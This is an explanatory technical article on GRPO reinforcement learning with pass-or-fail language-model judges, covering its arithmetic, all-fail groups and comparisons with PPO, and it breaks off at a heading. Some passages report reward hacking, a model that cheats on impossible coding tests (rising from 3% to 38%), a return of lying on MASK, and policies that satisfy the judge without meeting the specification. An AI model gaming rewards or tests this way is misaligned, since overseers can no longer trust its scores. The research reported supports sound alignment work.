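# Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) and preference specifications that are hard to satisfy

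## GRPO, written preference specifications and pass-or-fail judges

Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method for training language models. At each step, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and a scoring procedure gives each one a numerical reward. The algorithm then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the method in 2024 to improve a model's mathematics. Developers have since used it to train models to follow a written description of how they should respond, with a second language model judging whether each response fits.

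GRPO learns from differences between responses. If the model almost never writes a response that fits the description, GRPO has few differences to learn from. The model may then never learn the described behaviour, become unstable during training, or learn to satisfy the second model without doing what the description asks.

### What reinforcement learning does to a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and so, token by token, to every possible response. The model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses, is called the policy. Two samples from the same policy for the same prompt usually differ, and reinforcement learning uses that variation. Lambert describes the training loop in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook on training language models. The policy generates responses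 to prompts from a training set, a scorer rates them, and an optimiser slightly adjusts the model's weights based on the ratings. The updated policy then generates new responses, and the loop may run for thousands of rounds or more.

Each shift is the change to the weights that would make a given response more likely, multiplied by the response's advantage. The advantage measures how good the response was relative to the average, so a positive advantage raises the response's probability and a negative one lowers it. GRPO computes the advantage by comparing the response's reward with the rewards of the other responses to the same prompt.

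This differs from supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer supplies the response and the model learns to imitate it. Reinforcement learning uses only the policy's own attempts, so it cannot reward a response that the policy never samples.

Many runs also keep a frozen copy of the starting model and add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving too far from that copy during training. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains models on mathematics first and other reasoning later, omits the penalty to encourage exploration.

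### Where GRPO came from

Before GRPO, the usual algorithm for this work was Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO). PPO trains another network alongside the policy, the value model, which predicts at every token how much reward the response will eventually earn. The advantage is roughly the reward the response earns minus the value model's prediction.

In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) dropped the value model for two reasons. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train well, because usually only the last token receives a score, while the value model has to be accurate at every token. They instead sampled a group of responses to each question and used the group's average reward as the baseline for each response. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, using a learned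 model to score 64 responses to each question. Its accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

The method became widely known through a much larger model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used GRPO with rewards from simple rules. In mathematics, a response received 1 if its final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise, plus a reward for using the required format. One version of the model, R1-Zero, had no fine-tuning on demonstrations before this training. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* also argues, in its supplement, against using value models for long reasoning. A model that reasons at length often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so a half-finished response is a poor basis for predicting the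 final reward.

That supplement also compares PPO with GRPO on MATH. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when one of PPO's settings had its usual default value, but came close to GRPO when that setting was carefully tuned. The comparison covers one mid-sized model on one task. On this evidence, GRPO's appeal lies mainly in the memory, computation and tuning it saves, and less in a better final result. *Reasoning Curriculum* attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to the success of DeepSeek-R1. By 2026 the preference had spread. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PPO as the previously dominant approach and methods without a value model as the ones recent work favours.

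GRPO's place in the training recipe has since changed, as Lambert and Timbers (2026) show for DeepSeek's models in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. The recipe for V3.2 (December 2025) ended with a single GRPO run over mixed tasks. For V4 (April 2026), DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models in separate domains, then merged them by distillation, in which one student model learns to match the specialists' probabilities on responses the student itself has written. DeepSeek still uses GRPO for the specialists' reinforcement learning.

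Without a value model, GRPO cannot carry expectations about reward from one prompt to the next. It computes its baseline only from the rewards within each group, so the policy can learn from those rewards only if they differ.

### From a written specification to a reward

A program can check a mathematical answer against a reference more easily than it can check whether a reply is tactful or evasive. For such qualities, developers have long used a reward model, a network that learns from comparisons between responses and outputs a single score. DeepSeek-R1's final training stage included such models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

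A newer approach uses a preference specification, a written statement of how responses should be, which any given response either meets or breaks. A language model called the judge reads a response and the specification and returns a verdict of pass, for a reward of 1, or fail, for a reward of 0. A group is uniform if all its verdicts are the same and mixed otherwise. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) takes a related approach to tasks that are hard to verify, replacing reward models that give a single score with judging guided by rubrics, which are lists of criteria. The policy itself acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles.

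Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, described a training run that turns a whole constitution into a reward of 1 or 0. They mainly wanted to test whether later training that rewards rule-breaking undoes a model's character, so they first had to give a model a character. They took gpt-oss-20b, an openly released reasoning model from OpenAI, and wrote a constitution with five rules: never game an evaluation, be honest, prefer six listed cheeses to six others, favour America, and avoid serious harm. They wrote three versions, which differed mainly in the reasons given for the rules. They included the preferences for certain cheeses and for America because the original model had neither, which made any learning easy to see.

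The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its prompt contained the constitution, the user's message and the model's final answer, but not the model's private reasoning. The judge had to state whether the answer followed each rule, violated it or fell outside it, and then whether the answer had helped the user. The reward was 1 if the judge found no violation and found the answer helpful, and 0 otherwise. Answers to mathematics and coding problems also had to be correct. A typical training step used 58 prompts with 16 responses to each, or 928 responses, and the run lasted 60 steps. Only 16 of the 58 prompts were questions Claude had written so that the constitution's rules would apply. Most of the others were mathematics, coding and ordinary chat.

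Besides the constitution, the judge's prompt included instructions to count an open refusal of a harmful request as help, even if it was brief and unexplained. An answer that cited its own rules was not to count as help unless the user had asked why. These instructions go beyond the five rules and affect which responses earn a 1. In practice, the policy learns from the specification as a particular judge reads it under a particular prompt.

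The original gpt-oss-20b rarely chose the listed cheese or the American company when offered a pair. After GRPO, the models almost always did, on a test of 360 cheese questions and 600 company questions. This change cannot be credited to GRPO alone, because Khursheed and colleagues had already trained the model on 25 million tokens of synthetic documents about the constitution and on 5,104 worked question-and-answer pairs, so GRPO did not start from the model that rarely showed these preferences. On MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to assert things it believes to be false, lying fell during the two earlier stages but returned close to its original rate after GRPO, even though honesty was one of the rules the judge enforced. Each constitution went through the sequence only once, on a single model, so it is unknown how often other runs would repeat this pattern.

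### A running example

A smaller specification makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose it reads, "When the user states a false belief, say in the first sentence that it is false, give exactly one reason, do not hedge and do not praise." A user remarks that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon with the naked eye. The response "That is false. The wall is far too narrow to make out at that distance" meets the specification. A more conventional assistant might break all four requirements by calling it a fascinating question, saying that the matter is more complicated than it seems, and offering three considerations.

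The figures below are invented and describe no real model.

| Requirement | Share of the starting model's responses that meet it (invented) |
|---|---|
| The first sentence says that the belief is false | 20% |
| Exactly one reason | 60% |
| No hedging | 40% |
| No praise | 45% |
| All four together, if independent | about 2% |

The last row is the product of the four rates (0.20 × 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.0216), which assumes independence for convenience. The four rates alone allow a joint rate anywhere between 0 and 20%. The true figure is higher than 2% if blunt corrections also tend to be free of hedging and praise, and lower if the model softens a blunt opening with a compliment.

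### Four meanings of "hard to satisfy"

The observed pass rate (q) is the share of the policy's responses that the judge passes, and the true pass rate (p) is the share that actually meet the specification. A training run's log records only the judge's verdicts, so it gives q but not p. Developers tend to call a specification hard to satisfy when q is close to zero. At least four different situations fit that description, and they need different remedies.

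The starting model may be able to do what the specification requires but seldom do it. In the running example, one response in five opens by saying that the belief is false. Similarly, the original gpt-oss-20b rarely chose the American companies. In these cases the policy already gives the wanted behaviour some probability, so enough sampling will produce it.

A specification can be hard to satisfy even when no single requirement is, because all of them must be met at once. In the example, three of the four requirements are each met in at least 40% of responses, but all four are met together in only about 2%. A judge that returns one verdict for the whole specification gives 0 to a response that meets three requirements, the same as to one that meets none. Partial credit, a reward equal to the share of requirements met, would distinguish the two. The number of written rules can overstate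 the difficulty. The constitution of Khursheed and colleagues has five rules, but fewer apply to most prompts; the cheese rule, for example, doesn't apply to a question about tariffs.

More sampling doesn't help if the true pass rate is zero. The policy may be capable of the behaviour but never produce it unprompted, in which case a demonstration might be enough to start it off. Or there may be no honest way to pass. In ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks, the tests contradict the task description, so a model can pass only by cheating, for instance by special-casing the tests. Khursheed and colleagues used it to test gpt-oss-20b after reinforcement learning in other coding environments that left room for cheating. On one half of the benchmark, the share of tasks on which the model cheated rose from 3% to 38%. A preference specification with a judge may behave differently from coding tasks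 with automatic tests, but a specification that no response can honestly meet may still show passes in the log.

Finally, the policy may do what the specification asks while the judge seldom passes its responses. Failing a response that meets the specification is a false fail, and passing one that breaks it is a false pass. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) measured both errors in legal question answering, where human raters checked an automatic judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers. The raters called 72.0% of the answers correct, and the judge 62.1%. False fails made up 10.8% of all answers, or 15% of those the raters accepted, while false passes made up 0.9% of all answers. The judge tended to reject answers that were factually consistent but underspecified. The disagreement was moderate, in an evaluation of factual answers with official answers to compare them against. In the running example, a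 judge could be far stricter, for instance by counting every explanatory clause as a second reason. The log would then show almost no passes for a policy that already gave exactly one reason, and the fault would lie in the judge's prompt.

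## How GRPO turns pass and fail verdicts into a weight update

For a single prompt, most of the arithmetic in a GRPO training step is short enough to do by hand. The calculation here uses the remark about the Great Wall of China from the running example, and assumes that one response in a group of eight meets the specification and that the judge gets all eight verdicts right.

### One training step

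At the start of the step, the training program freezes a copy of the current policy. This copy, the old policy (π_old), writes G responses to the prompt. The judge gives response i a verdict rᵢ of 1 or 0, and GRPO turns the verdicts into advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std

Aᵢ is the advantage of response i, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the G verdicts. In the example, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the one pass has an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven fails has −0.38. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive factor, leaves the advantages unchanged. A judge that gave 10 for a pass and 5 for a fail would therefore train the policy in the same way. In a uniform group the formula becomes 0/0, which Vojnovic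 and Yun set to zero, so the group's verdicts add nothing to the update.

Every token of a response receives that response's advantage. In the passing reply, the words "That is false" get +2.65, and so do the words about distance, although only some of them helped to meet the specification. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this in *SPPO* as treating the whole response as a single action. Shao and colleagues also tried a finer version for mathematics, which did better than scoring only the final result. A separate model scored each reasoning step, and a token's advantage depended on the scores of the steps that followed. A judge that returns one verdict per response does not provide scores for individual steps.

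The next ingredient is a ratio that measures how far the update has already moved each token:

ρᵢₜ = π_θ(oᵢₜ) / π_old(oᵢₜ)

Here oᵢₜ is the t-th token of response i, and π_θ is the policy with the weights θ that the step is adjusting. Both probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the tokens that came before. The ratio starts at 1. Raising ρᵢₜAᵢ makes the tokens of a passing response more likely and those of a failing response less likely. To stop one batch of verdicts from moving the policy too far, GRPO takes over a limit from PPO and maximises this instead:

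min( ρᵢₜAᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ )

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of that range. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that the expression equals Aᵢ times the smaller of ρᵢₜ and 1 + ε for a pass, and Aᵢ times the larger of ρᵢₜ and 1 − ε for a fail. If ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10 when the old policy wrote it, further increases no longer raise the objective once the probability reaches 0.12 after a pass, and further decreases no longer raise it once the probability reaches 0.08 after a fail. Clipping does not reduce the correction when a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction, down after a pass or up after a fail.

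Clipping matters only when training reuses the same responses for several updates. Shao and colleagues made one update per batch of responses, so every ratio was still 1 when they computed the update. Mroueh made ten updates per batch in an experiment described below.

The last ingredient is the KL penalty, which compares the policy with the frozen reference model, π_ref, usually the model at the start of training:

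Dᵢₜ = u − log u − 1, where u = π_ref(oᵢₜ) / π_θ(oᵢₜ)

The penalty is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. It is 0.19 if the policy has doubled a token's probability (u = 0.5) and 0.31 if the policy has halved it (u = 2). A coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. Shao and colleagues used 0.04, while Wang and colleagues used 0 to encourage exploration.

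Put together, GRPO's objective is the average over prompts of

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ [ min( ρᵢₜAᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ) − βDᵢₜ ]

The inner sum runs over the Lᵢ tokens of response i, and the outer sum runs over the G responses. Dividing by Lᵢ gives each token in a longer response a smaller share of that response's advantage. If the passing reply about the Great Wall has 20 tokens, each token gets a weight of 2.65/20, or about 0.13. In a failing reply of 200 tokens, each token gets −0.38/200, or about −0.002. The optimiser then takes a small step in the direction that increases the objective.

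PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. Shao and colleagues moved it out of the reward to keep the advantage simple. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that a penalty inside the reward changes the group's mean and standard deviation, and therefore the weight that each verdict carries. When they put the penalty inside the reward for training on mathematics problems, training collapsed. They also found that the usual method penalises each token only for its own departure from the reference model and ignores how an early token affects later ones through their context. In their main experiment with a large model, penalising each token for the later departures as well raised the share of mathematics problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

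### The advantages of a pass and a fail

With verdicts of 1 and 0, the advantage depends only on how many responses passed. Let k be the number of passes and q = k/G the group's pass share. The mean verdict is q. Because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the mean of the squared verdicts is also q, so the variance is q − q², or q(1 − q). Putting these into the formula for the advantage gives:

pass: (1 − q) / √(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q)/q)

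fail: −q / √(q(1 − q)) = −√(q/(1 − q))

The table below gives the values for groups of eight. The last column is the sum of the advantages of all the passes. The advantages of the fails sum to the negative of that number, since the advantages in a group always sum to zero.

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail | Sum over the passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
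| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |

A rare pass therefore gets a large push upwards, while the many fails each get a small push downwards. When passes are common, a lone fail gets the large push downwards and the passes each get a small push upwards. Even so, the total push in each direction is smaller in a group with one pass than in an evenly divided group, at 2.65 against 4.

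Vojnovic and Yun, like Yao and colleagues, compute the standard deviation by dividing by G. Implementations that use the sample standard deviation divide by G − 1 instead, which makes the advantages slightly smaller. For a group of eight, this multiplies each advantage by √(7/8), or 0.935, so +2.65 becomes +2.47 and −0.38 becomes −0.35. For a group of 64, the advantages shrink by under 1%.

### What the updates maximise

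Dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO's objective different from the average reward, which for pass-or-fail verdicts is the pass rate. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out what GRPO increases instead, leaving out clipping and the KL penalty.

Imagine a group so large that its pass share equals the policy's observed pass rate, q. The average update for one prompt is then the average, over the policy's responses o, of

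[(r − q) / √(q(1 − q))] ∇log π_θ(o)

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. Two facts simplify the expression. A policy's probabilities always sum to 1, so the average of ∇log π_θ(o) over its own responses is zero, and the subtracted q drops out. The average of r∇log π_θ(o) is ∇q, the direction that raises the pass rate. What remains is

∇q / √(q(1 − q)) = ∇[2 arcsin(√q)]

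With large groups, GRPO therefore maximises 2 arcsin(√q), averaged over prompts, where q is the observed pass rate. Yao and colleagues derive the same function. If the judge never errs, q equals the true pass rate p, and the objective is 2 arcsin(√p). Otherwise, the objective still depends on the observed pass rate, which includes false passes.

The function rises from 0 at a pass rate of 0 to about 3.14 at a pass rate of 1. Its slope, 1/√(q(1 − q)), is 2 at q = 0.5 and grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1. Raising the pass rate on one prompt from 2% to 4% increases the objective by 0.12, while raising it on another from 50% to 52% increases it by 0.04. Compared with plain averaging, GRPO gives extra weight to prompts on which the policy almost never or almost always passes.

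A rarely met specification can still be slow to learn despite the steep slope, because the pass rate q responds weakly to changes in the policy when passes are rare. In a toy policy whose only adjustable number is the logarithm of its odds of passing, a small increase in that number raises q by q(1 − q) times the increase. GRPO's push on the number is the slope multiplied by q(1 − q), which gives √(q(1 − q)). This is 0.14 at a pass rate of 2% and 0.5 at 50%, so the push is between three and four times weaker at 2%. Under plain averaging, it would be about thirteen times weaker.

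Real groups are small, and this weakens the effect further. Davis and Recht give the exact objective for a group of any size. Take one response and suppose that s of the other G − 1 responses pass. Changing this response's verdict from fail to pass raises its advantage by

w(s) = √((G − s − 1)/(s + 1)) + √(s/(G − s))

The objective is then

h(q) = (1/G) Σₛ w(s) × (probability that at least s + 1 of G responses pass)

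with s running from 0 to G − 1. (Davis and Recht also include the small constant that implementations add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The larger it is, the closer the objective comes to plain averaging.) The slope of h at a pass rate near zero is √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for groups of eight, whereas the slope of the arcsine function has no upper limit.

The table compares slopes calculated from these formulas with those of two other methods that Davis and Recht analyse. REINFORCE, the classic form of this kind of learning, weights each response by its raw reward. Rejection sampling discards failed responses and fine-tunes the model on those that pass. With large groups, this maximises the logarithm of the pass rate.

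| Method | Slope at 2% | Slope at 50% | Slope at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| GRPO, groups of 64 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 5.9 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 7.1 | 2 | 7.1 |
| Rejection sampling, very large groups | 50 | 2 | 1.02 |

With groups of eight responses, a prompt with a 2% pass rate gets only about 1.4 times as much weight as a prompt with a 50% pass rate. GRPO gives hard prompts most of their extra weight only when the groups are large.

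Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain pass rate. All of them rise with the pass rate, so they have the same maximum on a single prompt, and a policy that could pass every prompt every time would maximise them all. The choice matters when the model can't do its best on every prompt at once, and it also affects the path of training. Davis and Recht expect the best choice to vary by task. Some variants of GRPO leave out the division by the standard deviation, which brings the objective back to the plain pass rate.

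### Where the KL penalty lets the pass rate settle

Without a KL penalty, the objective keeps rising until the policy passes every time. The penalty pulls the other way, and Mroueh calculates where the two forces balance. The calculation treats training as a series of rounds. In each round the training program measures the current pass rate, fixes the advantages accordingly, and finds the best possible policy under the penalty, without clipping. Let qₙ be the pass rate after round n and q_ref the starting model's pass rate. In terms of odds, meaning q/(1 − q), Mroueh's result is

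odds after round n = starting odds × exp( 1 / (β√(qₙ₋₁(1 − qₙ₋₁) + δ)) )

where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each round starts again from the original odds and multiplies them by a factor that depends on the previous round's pass rate. The factor is large when that rate was near 0 or 1 and smallest when it was 50%.

If the starting model passes 2% of the time and β is 1, a very strong penalty, the pass rate goes to 96% in the first round, 80% in the second and 20% in the third, then stays close to 20%. With the same starting rate and β at 0.04, it reaches almost 100% in one round and stays there. Mroueh proves that any resting point is above the starting rate, provided the starting rate is above zero. A starting rate of zero stays at zero, because multiplying odds of zero still gives zero. The pass rate may also never settle, as in Mroueh's calculations with a starting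 rate of 0.1% and β at 5, where the values do not converge.

Actual training moves in small steps and raises success rates much less. Mroueh trained a model with half a billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, with groups of 16 and β at 0.1, and its average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. Success climbed quickly to 100% on some of the tracked questions and went up and down on others. It hardly changed on questions that the starting model never solved, as the theory implies. The measured rates came closer to the calculated resting points during training and then stopped improving, which Mroueh attributes to computational and statistical error.

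Vojnovic and Yun ask a related question, namely how the finished policy combines the preferences behind the reward with those of the reference model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older approach based on a reward model, the answer is well known. The final probability of a response is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). For GRPO, they find that a policy which training no longer changes satisfies

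π(o) = π_ref(o) / (1 − x), where x = (P(o) − P̄)/β

P(o) is the average advantage that response o would receive in a group drawn from the policy, and P̄ is the average of P(o) over the policy's own responses. With groups of two, this reduces to comparing responses in pairs, and the advantages are +1 and −1 whenever the rewards differ by any amount.

When verdicts are pass or fail, all passing responses have the same P(o), so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The judge's verdicts therefore change how often the policy passes, but passing responses keep the relative frequencies they had under the reference model. In the running example, if nearly all of the reference model's few passing replies mention distance, nearly all of the trained policy's passing replies will too.

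Vojnovic and Yun also calculate how often the final policy chooses the better of two answers, and the same algebra applies to passing and failing. With very large groups and any starting pass rate above zero, the final pass rate is at least 1/(1 + β²), or 99.8% when β is 0.04. With groups of two, it is at least 1 − β, or 96% for the same β. When the starting pass rate is 2% and β is 1, their formula for large groups gives a final pass rate of 52%, compared with 20% from Mroueh's formula and 5% from the RLHF formula.

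The 52% and 20% figures differ because the two calculations measure the KL divergence in opposite directions. Mroueh averages over the policy's responses. Vojnovic and Yun show that the penalty in GRPO's actual objective changes the policy as if the average were over the reference model's responses. The penalty therefore mainly discourages the policy from dropping responses that the reference model is likely to produce. But at the small values of β in common use, both calculations give a final pass rate close to 100%, so a weak KL penalty is unlikely to be the reason a policy fails to learn a specification that it sometimes meets.

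### Comparison with PPO's value model

PPO computes its advantages using a value model, and a setting called λ controls how heavily it relies on that model's predictions. When λ is 1, PPO only subtracts the predictions from the final reward. Lower values partly replace the final reward with predictions for later tokens, which is called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping makes the advantages less noisy, but any error in the value model then distorts them.

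On long mathematical answers, Wang and colleagues found that the value model distinguished correct from incorrect responses only near the end, too late to assign useful credit to earlier steps. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 45.0% before training, 44.1% after PPO and 47.1% after GRPO with groups of eight. Their method, SPPO, keeps a value model but has it predict a single number, the chance of success on the prompt. It needs only one response per prompt and scored 48.1%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO improved on the starting score, but the three methods ranked in the same order. The problem seems to come from predicting a value at every token, since a value model that made one prediction per prompt worked well.

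In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested PPO and GRPO under a much wider range of conditions. ("Critic" is another name for the value model.) They did more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and varied the number of responses per update, how heavily PPO bootstrapped, and the task. The tasks were two simulated control problems with episodes of 5, 25 or 200 actions, mathematics questions, and jobs done by typing commands into a computer terminal over up to 64 turns. Both methods used the same objective apart from the advantages, with no KL penalty in the language-model runs.

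PPO generally led when each update used few responses, and GRPO caught up as the number grew. The scores below are average percentages on test benchmarks. The PPO column shows the best PPO variant for each number of responses, which slightly favours PPO.

| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | Best PPO variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 43.0 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 45.2 |
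| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 47.3 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 48.1 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| Terminal jobs | 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 |
| Terminal jobs | 512 | 32.9 | 38.8 |
| Terminal jobs | 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 |

How GRPO compared with PPO depended on how heavily PPO bootstrapped. In mathematics, GRPO overtook the most heavily bootstrapped PPO variant at 1,024 responses and above, but only matched the two lighter variants. On longer and more complex tasks, PPO kept its lead up to larger batch sizes. On the harder control problem, a simulated running robot, lightly bootstrapped PPO was still ahead with 200 actions per episode and 65,536 episodes per update. The terminal results are less certain than the others because Wei and colleagues trained each model only once.

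They explain the pattern by asking how closely an update points in the direction that would really raise the expected reward. For B responses per update, the expected agreement (the cosine of the angle between the two directions) is roughly

c / √(1 + ν/B)

c is the agreement that remains when sampling noise has averaged out, and ν measures that noise. Larger batches reduce ν/B but cannot raise the agreement above c. In the running-robot task, PPO usually had less noise than GRPO but always had a lower c, so it did better with small batches and lost its advantage with large ones. GRPO's noise in that task grew from 144 to 4,032 as episodes lengthened from 5 to 200 actions. This fits with GRPO catching up later on long tasks, where one reward has to cover more decisions. Wei and colleagues measured c and ν on whole training runs only for the control problems, so for language models the explanation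 relies on the similar pattern of scores.

The computation required follows the same pattern. On the terminal jobs, PPO with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the computation, an estimated 91 hours of GPU time against 342. At 2,048 responses per update, the methods tied, and GRPO needed 18% to 29% less computation because it had no value model to train. A developer whose judge is too slow or expensive to grade many responses per update has some reason to consider PPO.

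It is uncertain how far this carries over to a specification that the policy seldom meets. The rewards in these language-model runs came from reference answers and automatic tests, not a judge. Wei and colleagues also kept only the mathematics questions that another model had solved in one to four of five attempts. This filter removed most questions with a pass rate like the running example's 2%, for which a group of eight usually contains no pass.

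## Why nothing is learned when every response gets the same verdict

At a pass rate of 2%, most groups of eight responses contain no passes. Each verdict then equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero, just as it is when all eight responses pass. The average reward in the training log differs between the two cases, but the optimiser receives the same eight zeros in both.

### How often a group is uniform

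At an observed pass rate of q, the probability that a group of G responses is uniform is

q^G + (1 − q)^G

The first term is the probability that all the responses pass, and the second is the probability that they all fail. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) gives the formula with the true pass rate p in place of q.

| Pass rate | Uniform, G = 8 | Uniform, G = 16 | Uniform, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
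| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 2% | 85% | 72% | 27% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | practically never |

With groups of eight and a pass rate of 2%, a developer needs about seven groups, or 54 responses and verdicts, to get one mixed group. At 0.1%, that rises to about 125 groups, or 1,000 responses. Mixed groups are as rare at 98% as at 2%, but at 98% the uniform groups are nearly all passes and the policy has little left to learn.

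*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the average update towards passing when groups whose responses all get the same verdict contribute nothing. As the pass rate approaches zero, the update shrinks in proportion to it. By this formula, the update is about nine times weaker at a 2% pass rate than at 50% with groups of eight, but only three to four times weaker with very large groups.

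Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) point out in *GHPO* that all-fail groups waste the computation used to generate and grade their responses, and make updates noisier because the number of prompts contributing to an update varies from step to step. For example, in a batch of 32 prompts with eight responses each and a 2% pass rate on every prompt, about five groups on average would contain both passes and failures, but the number would range from one to nine in most steps.

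### What still moves the weights

When every advantage in a group is zero, the KL penalty is the only part of GRPO's objective that can still produce a gradient from that group. If the penalty's coefficient, β, is 0, the group has no effect on the policy. Even if β is positive, the group has little effect in the first steps, because the policy still matches the reference model and the penalty is at its minimum. The penalty starts to matter once training on other prompts has moved the policy away from the reference model.

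Suppose training on other prompts has raised the share of replies that open with "That is false" from 20% to 40%. On one prompt, every reply still contains a compliment or a hedge, so they all fail and the better openings get no credit. The reference model opens that way less often, so the penalty pushes the share back towards 20%. Over many steps, all-fail groups can undo partial progress towards a specification. Agrawal and colleagues describe the risk as drift, or even unlearning, on hard prompts.

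This pull is weak at common settings. Consider the toy policy from the previous section, whose only adjustable number is the logarithm of its odds of passing, with groups of eight and β at 0.04. When the pass rate q is low, the verdicts push that number up by about 2.65q on average across all groups, including uniform ones, while the penalty pulls it down by at most 0.04q. An occasional mixed group should therefore far outweigh the penalty. The penalty acts alone only on prompts where passes almost never appear.

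A small run by Mukherjee, in *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, shows what happens when the penalty acts alone. A model with 1.5 billion parameters had to summarise Reddit posts in about 20 characters, with a reward that depended on length and involved no judge. The model instead began to fill every response with random numbers up to the length limit, so all eight responses in each group had the same length and the same reward. By then it had moved far from its starting point. With all advantages at zero, the optimiser could only reduce the penalty. The measured divergence fell quickly and stayed low for the rest of the run, but the reward did not recover.

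### How common all-fail groups are in practice

Agrawal and colleagues counted the mathematics problems on which two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models earned no reward, before and after one pass of GRPO through the training problems. DAPO-MATH is a harder collection than MATH.

| Model | Problems | No reward before | No reward after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | MATH | 45.6% | 39.9% |
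| 1.5 billion parameters | DAPO-MATH | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | MATH | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| 7 billion parameters | DAPO-MATH | 79.2% | 77.5% |

An epoch of training reduced the share by less than six percentage points in every case, and the larger model improved less than the smaller one.

In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on 200 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Over the run, 83% of responses earned no reward. In 74% of the groups of four, all the responses got the same reward and so had zero advantage. The reward stayed near zero for roughly 600 steps. If every task had had the same 17% pass rate throughout, only about 47% of groups would have had identical rewards. The passes must have clustered on certain tasks or in certain stretches of training, so the average pass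 rate alone doesn't show how few groups contributed to learning.

Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 52% of the roughly 900,000 competition problems in the NuminaMath-1.5 collection. They infer that over half of such a dataset would probably give a weaker model no reward to learn from. The failure rate is a rougher guide than a count of groups with no correct response, since a model that fails a problem once may still solve it in one of eight attempts.

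*RuACT* (2026) studied a setting closer to written preference specifications. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, with a second model judging each response against a list of written criteria. Each criterion was checked against a group of eight responses, for about 123,000 such checks in total. No response met the criterion in 25% of the checks, and all eight met it in 36%. The combined share barely changed during training. The reward was a weighted sum over the criteria, so a criterion that no response met had no effect on how the responses compared, while the other criteria still counted. *CriPO* (2026) also used GRPO with lists of criteria and likewise found that unmet criteria persisted.

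When the reward is a sum of scores on several criteria, it is rare for every response in a group to earn nothing. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports that its uniform groups almost always arose because every response met every criterion. With a single pass-or-fail verdict, all-pass and all-fail groups are both common. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account, reports that easy prompts drift towards all passes while hard ones stay at all fails, so the model can learn from a narrower range of prompts as it improves. The share of uniform groups can therefore rise even when training is going well, and a developer has to log the two kinds separately to know which is growing.

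### Can GRPO teach what the starting model never does?

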